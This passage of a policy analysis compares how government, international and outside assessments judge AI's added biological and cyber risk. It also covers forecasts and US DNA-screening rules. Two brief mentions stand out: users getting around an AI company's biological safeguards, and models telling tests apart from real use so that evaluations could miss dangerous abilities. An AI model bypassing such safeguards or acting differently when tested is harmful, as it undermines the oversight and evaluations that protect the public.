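American agencies take the threat to infrastructure seriously but connect it only loosely to AI. The U.S. Intelligence Community wrote in its 2026 assessment that hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, along with ransomware groups, could already carry out destructive attacks on American infrastructure. The cyber section does not mention AI. It describes a March 2026 attack on a US medical technology company, after which a group linked to Iran claimed to have erased 200,000 systems. If hostile groups can already do this, AI's main effect may be to increase the number of attacks and of people able to launch them.

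Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, went further when she presented the assessment to the Senate, saying that AI "will likely accelerate" cyber threats (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). She cited an August 2025 operation in which attackers used an AI tool to extort organisations in several countries, including government bodies, health care providers and public health emergency services. The failure of such services could kill people, but Gabbard described the operation as data extortion, in which criminals typically threaten to publish or withhold stolen information, and she did not mention any deaths. The agencies also reported no deaths from AI-assisted attacks in the cyber section of the written assessment.

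Such a death would be difficult to recognise. Investigators would have to show that a patient died because of the disruption and not from the illness that brought them to hospital. They would also have to show that the attackers used AI and could not have done the same damage without it. The fact that these documents report no such death is therefore only weak evidence that none has occurred.

The executive order that led to the DHS report also required the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure to assess AI risks in sectors such as energy, water and health care, including the use of AI to plan or scale up attacks. In *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, the US Government Accountability Office (2024), which audits the government for Congress, checked 17 such assessments against six basic steps and found that none had fully completed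 all six.

Only one of the 17 assessments identified how likely the risks were, and none measured both the likelihood of an event and the harm it would do, which an estimate of deaths would require. The agencies had only 90 days to complete them, and the template from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) omitted some information that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) considered necessary. DHS issued a better template in August 2024, but GAO found that it still did not fully cover likelihood. DHS agreed to fix this.

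## Where do the assessments disagree, and why?

The assessments mostly agree that AI is making dangerous knowledge easier to use and cyberattacks easier to launch. They disagree about how much this adds to the danger, whom it helps most, and how much evidence is needed to justify a warning.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is the seventh document in this comparison. The UN General Assembly created the 40-member panel in 2025, and its first findings appeared in this report in July 2026. The members serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for the UN. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

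| Document | Date | Biological verdict | Cyber verdict | Main actor feared | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government | Oct 2023 | Impact "still limited" | Limited help so far | Less skilled attackers | Probability yardstick in Annex B only |
| DHS | June 2024 | AI may make attacks easier | Outside its subject | Malicious actors in general | None; mostly "may" and "could" |
| Bengio | Jan 2025 | Some barriers falling; large risks hard to rule out | Growing but limited | No single one | Real-world effect unclear |
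| National Academies | March 2025 | Tools can design toxins but not new viruses | Outside its subject | Not assessed | Firm about existing tools |
| Bengio and colleagues | Feb 2026 | Probably substantial help; effect on risk unclear | Criminals and states already use AI | Novices and experts | Very uncertain on biology, firmer on cyber |
| US intelligence agencies | March 2026 | New threats possible; no link to AI | Serious threat; AI barely mentioned | States | No odds |
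| United Nations panel | July 2026 | Less expertise needed; extent "poorly understood" | Risk to critical infrastructure | Private actors, including novices | No confident conclusion on biology |

The UN panel is not fully independent of the international reports, because Bengio chairs those reports and co-chairs the panel, and the panel repeatedly cites the 2026 edition. Their similar verdicts on biology are therefore weaker evidence than similar verdicts from two separate investigations would be.

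### Disagreements that come from scope and date

In January 2025 the International AI Safety Report found large-scale risks increasingly hard to rule out, and two months later the National Academies reported that no available tool could design a virus from scratch. These findings could both be true because the Academies studied AI-enabled biological tools, while the International AI Safety Report relied mainly on tests of general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. A chatbot that helps someone reproduce a known pathogen is dangerous even if no tool can design a new virus.

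The two documents also focus on different scales of harm. The Academies' committee was most concerned about epidemics and pandemics, so it could describe the threat from toxins as local.

The 2023 British assessment and the 2026 international one differ largely because they were written at different times. AI models changed so much in between that one person could have agreed with each assessment when it was published.

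Different mandates also explain some of the disagreement. The resolution that created the UN panel limits it to non-military matters, so the panel left out military uses of chemical and biological technology. Its attention to private actors doesn't mean its members consider governments harmless.

### Whether physical barriers still stop novices

People who have seen the same evidence still draw different conclusions. Sceptics start from the National Academies' point that a biological threat materialises only when somebody produces the agent, which still takes materials, equipment and practical skill. The trial with 153 novices, in which AI gave no significant advantage, supports them.

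Others argue that these barriers are getting lower. AI systems can now troubleshoot experiments from live video and audio, so a novice who cannot describe what went wrong may no longer need to. Bengio and colleagues also reported that AI agents could operate biological design tools and laboratory equipment, and that chat interfaces were letting people without training use specialist software. Even the Academies' committee expected that better automated laboratories might ease the bottleneck in building and testing designs.

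The sceptics have the better evidence for mid-2025 models, but their case is weaker for late-2026 models. Repeating the trial with current systems would be more informative than another written test. Some of the remaining barriers also depend on regulation. For example, dangerous DNA is hard to buy only if suppliers check what they are selling and to whom.

### "Cannot rule it out" or "not yet shown"

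A model may answer most questions about pathogens correctly even though nobody has shown that it helps a person make one. The AI companies that added safeguards in 2025 treated that uncertainty as reason enough to act, while the UK government in 2023 and the National Academies in 2025 based their ratings on what researchers had demonstrated.

The argument for caution is that a missed warning could lead to thousands of deaths, while an unnecessary filter inconveniences some biologists. Proof of the danger may also come too late, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". They add that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities, and a reassuring result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

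The argument for waiting is that almost no risk can be ruled out. If every powerful model fails a standard that requires ruling out risk, officials can't use that standard to tell which models are dangerous. Acting early could also hinder medical research that uses the same capabilities, and it may leave governments stuck with measures that don't work.

Each standard suits a different purpose. "Cannot rule it out" is a sensible trigger for an inexpensive safeguard that a company can later remove, but it is a poor rating of risk because it fits a probability of 0.01% as well as one of 10%. In a statement of research priorities after a conference in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) asked for practical thresholds for unacceptable risk and more uplift studies. Officials would have less to argue about afterwards if they chose the threshold before seeing the results.

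### States or small groups

The US intelligence agencies write mainly about states. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, reads their latest assessment as treating AI as part of a geopolitical competition with China as the most prominent rival. This emphasis is reasonable because states have the laboratories, money and trained staff to act on information from AI, and their hackers can already damage infrastructure. A state's weapon could also kill far more people than anything a small group is likely to build.

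The UN panel was more concerned that AI might let "novice private actors" misuse biotechnology and hacking tools. Small groups lack the expertise that AI supplies, and some are not deterred by the prospect of being caught, whereas a government with an established weapons programme gains little from a chatbot and has to fear retaliation.

States could easily be the larger danger overall even if small groups account for more of the danger that AI adds. The assessments seldom separate total danger from added danger. I expect the case that small groups account for more of the added danger to be stronger in biology than in hacking, where skilled criminals and state-linked attackers are already using AI.

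### Experts or novices

Bengio and colleagues describe an unresolved debate over whether AI mostly makes skilled attackers more efficient or mostly lets unskilled ones take part. Experts are better placed to use AI's help because they can spot wrong answers, often have access to a laboratory, and already know how to do the physical work. OpenAI's warning about o1 concerned experts, and newer AI "co-scientists" can meaningfully support leading researchers.

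The argument for worrying about novices is that there are many of them, so even a small improvement in each one's chances of success could matter if it applied to hundreds of thousands of people.

The laboratory trial slightly favours the view that experts gain more, but the evidence that AI helps experts depends heavily on ratings of written plans.

### Attempts and success

An invented example shows how these disagreements affect the overall risk. Suppose there are two serious attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of killing at least 100 people. If the six attempts over 2027–2029 are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. The other rows change the number of attempts, the chance of success, or both.

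| Invented scenario | Attempts a year | Chance that each succeeds | Chance of at least one event, 2027–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1% | 6% |
| AI raises attempts only | 3 | 1% | 9% |
| AI raises success only | 2 | 2% | 11% |
| AI raises both | 3 | 2% | 17% |

Nearly all the published evidence is about whether an attack would succeed, but it covers only parts of that question and doesn't establish how likely a real attack is to succeed. The UK government considered what models could do in 2023, and the National Academies focused on the design of toxins and pathogens. The international reports add test scores and uplift studies that use harmless stand-ins.

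Published tests provide almost no information about the number of attempts, because researchers recruit the participants. Intelligence agencies are more likely to know, but their public assessment does not include a count.

AI companies can see some of what their users do, but not what they intend. Press coverage of Anthropic's September 2026 threat report described scientists using its models to develop biological weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) is more careful. It says that users got around the company's biological safeguards, including regional access restrictions, but that Anthropic called them "working scientists" and did not assert that they meant harm. These cases therefore cannot simply go into the table as attempts.

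### Why the evidence is thin

Because of secrecy and legal limits on weapons testing, even the people who run the tests are unsure how well their results apply to a real weapon.

Much of the public evidence comes from the companies that sell the models. In the 2026 international report, the chart that compares AI with experts on weapon-related tests uses results from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The uplift study that found substantial help came from Anthropic's own testing. This might bias the results, but the direction is hard to guess because a company may want its model to look powerful but may also want a result that lets it release the model with fewer restrictions.

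Companies also withhold some results as too sensitive to publish. Evaluators usually test one tool at a time, although an attacker might combine several. Bengio and colleagues could not say whether the tests make the danger look larger or smaller than it is.

### Outside estimates that give odds

Researchers outside government have been more willing to give numbers. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist estimated a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. The questions concerned the risk in 2028, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large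 language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

The survey leaves out attacks that kill between 100 and 100,000 people, so it cannot give the odds of a mass-casualty event as defined here. The phrase "human-caused" on its own could also include a laboratory accident.

The participants seem to have underestimated AI. Most did not expect it to beat people at the virology test until after 2030, but it had already done so, according to an article on Wish Pittsburgh. At least one condition for the higher estimate therefore appears to have been met. The participants' apparent error is also a reason to treat both percentages as rough, because people who misjudge what AI can do may also misjudge its effects.

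*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses a simple model based on historical cases and expert judgment. The model assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and helps them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%.

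The study equates this to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Most years would have no such epidemic. The trial with 153 novices was too small to detect a 10-point improvement reliably, so its result does not rule out the gain assumed in this model.

The estimated risk rises fivefold in the survey and almost sevenfold in the model. Both figures are useful indications of scale, but they depend on expert judgment about events with very few precedents.

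### Too alarmist or too slow?

The UK government acknowledged in 2023 that some experts think the danger is exaggerated, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some people play down what AI can currently do in biology. This criticism has some merit because of what the assessments chose to cover. The UK paper deliberately concentrated on evidence of risk, and the 2026 international report covers "emerging risks", where scientific understanding is most limited. Reports with this focus can make the danger seem greater than the evidence justifies, even if every sentence in them is accurate.

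The reports also include the reassuring results. Bengio and colleagues reported the studies that found little or no uplift, and the view that physical barriers still hold novices back. The UN panel set out to weigh benefits as well as risks and still concluded that AI was lowering the expertise needed for biological weapons.

The opposite complaint is that the reports arrive too late. For example, the 2026 international edition's conclusion about fully automated cyberattacks held for only about two months. The UN panel warns that by the time good evidence exists, it may be too late to act on it, and it plans to publish short briefs on pressing topics between its annual reports.

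The panel's preliminary report was quicker. In July 2026 it reported that Mozilla had fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, compared with roughly 20 to 30 a month in 2025. But that figure came from Mozilla's own account of working with an Anthropic model. A faster report has to rely more on companies' claims, because independent researchers need time to check them.

### What US policy implies

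US policy suggests that official concern about AI and biology survived the change of administration. In April 2024 the Biden White House issued OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) under its executive order on AI. The framework encouraged makers of custom DNA to screen for dangerous requests. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

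The stricter replacement came on 5 November 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, recipients of federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers, which must check both the customer and the sequence. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the momentum behind screening partly to rare bipartisan agreement on national security.

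The policy still leaves gaps. It takes effect in stages over 340 days and does not cover machines already in use, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by the journal *Science*. It also doesn't bind buyers without federal funding, who could include the lone attackers that many experts worry about. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend the rules to these buyers.

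The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, bans federal funding for research that makes pathogens more dangerous in specified ways. The ban covers plans to make such a pathogen from a computer-generated design, but the policy generally allows purely computational work, including the use of AI to design new biological agents, unless a country or organisation of concern is involved. It also sets up a group of officials to monitor advances in AI and biology.

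Both policies put most of their controls on physical materials and laboratory work, and few on AI models. This fits the National Academies' view that physical production is the main bottleneck. It may also reflect the administration's wish to speed up research with AI, the aim of the Genesis Mission described in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

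We therefore can't infer much about what the rest of the government thought from the fact that the intelligence agencies said almost nothing in March 2026. The policies don't show how likely officials think an attack is, though, because screening DNA orders could be worth the cost whether the annual chance is 0.1% or 5%.
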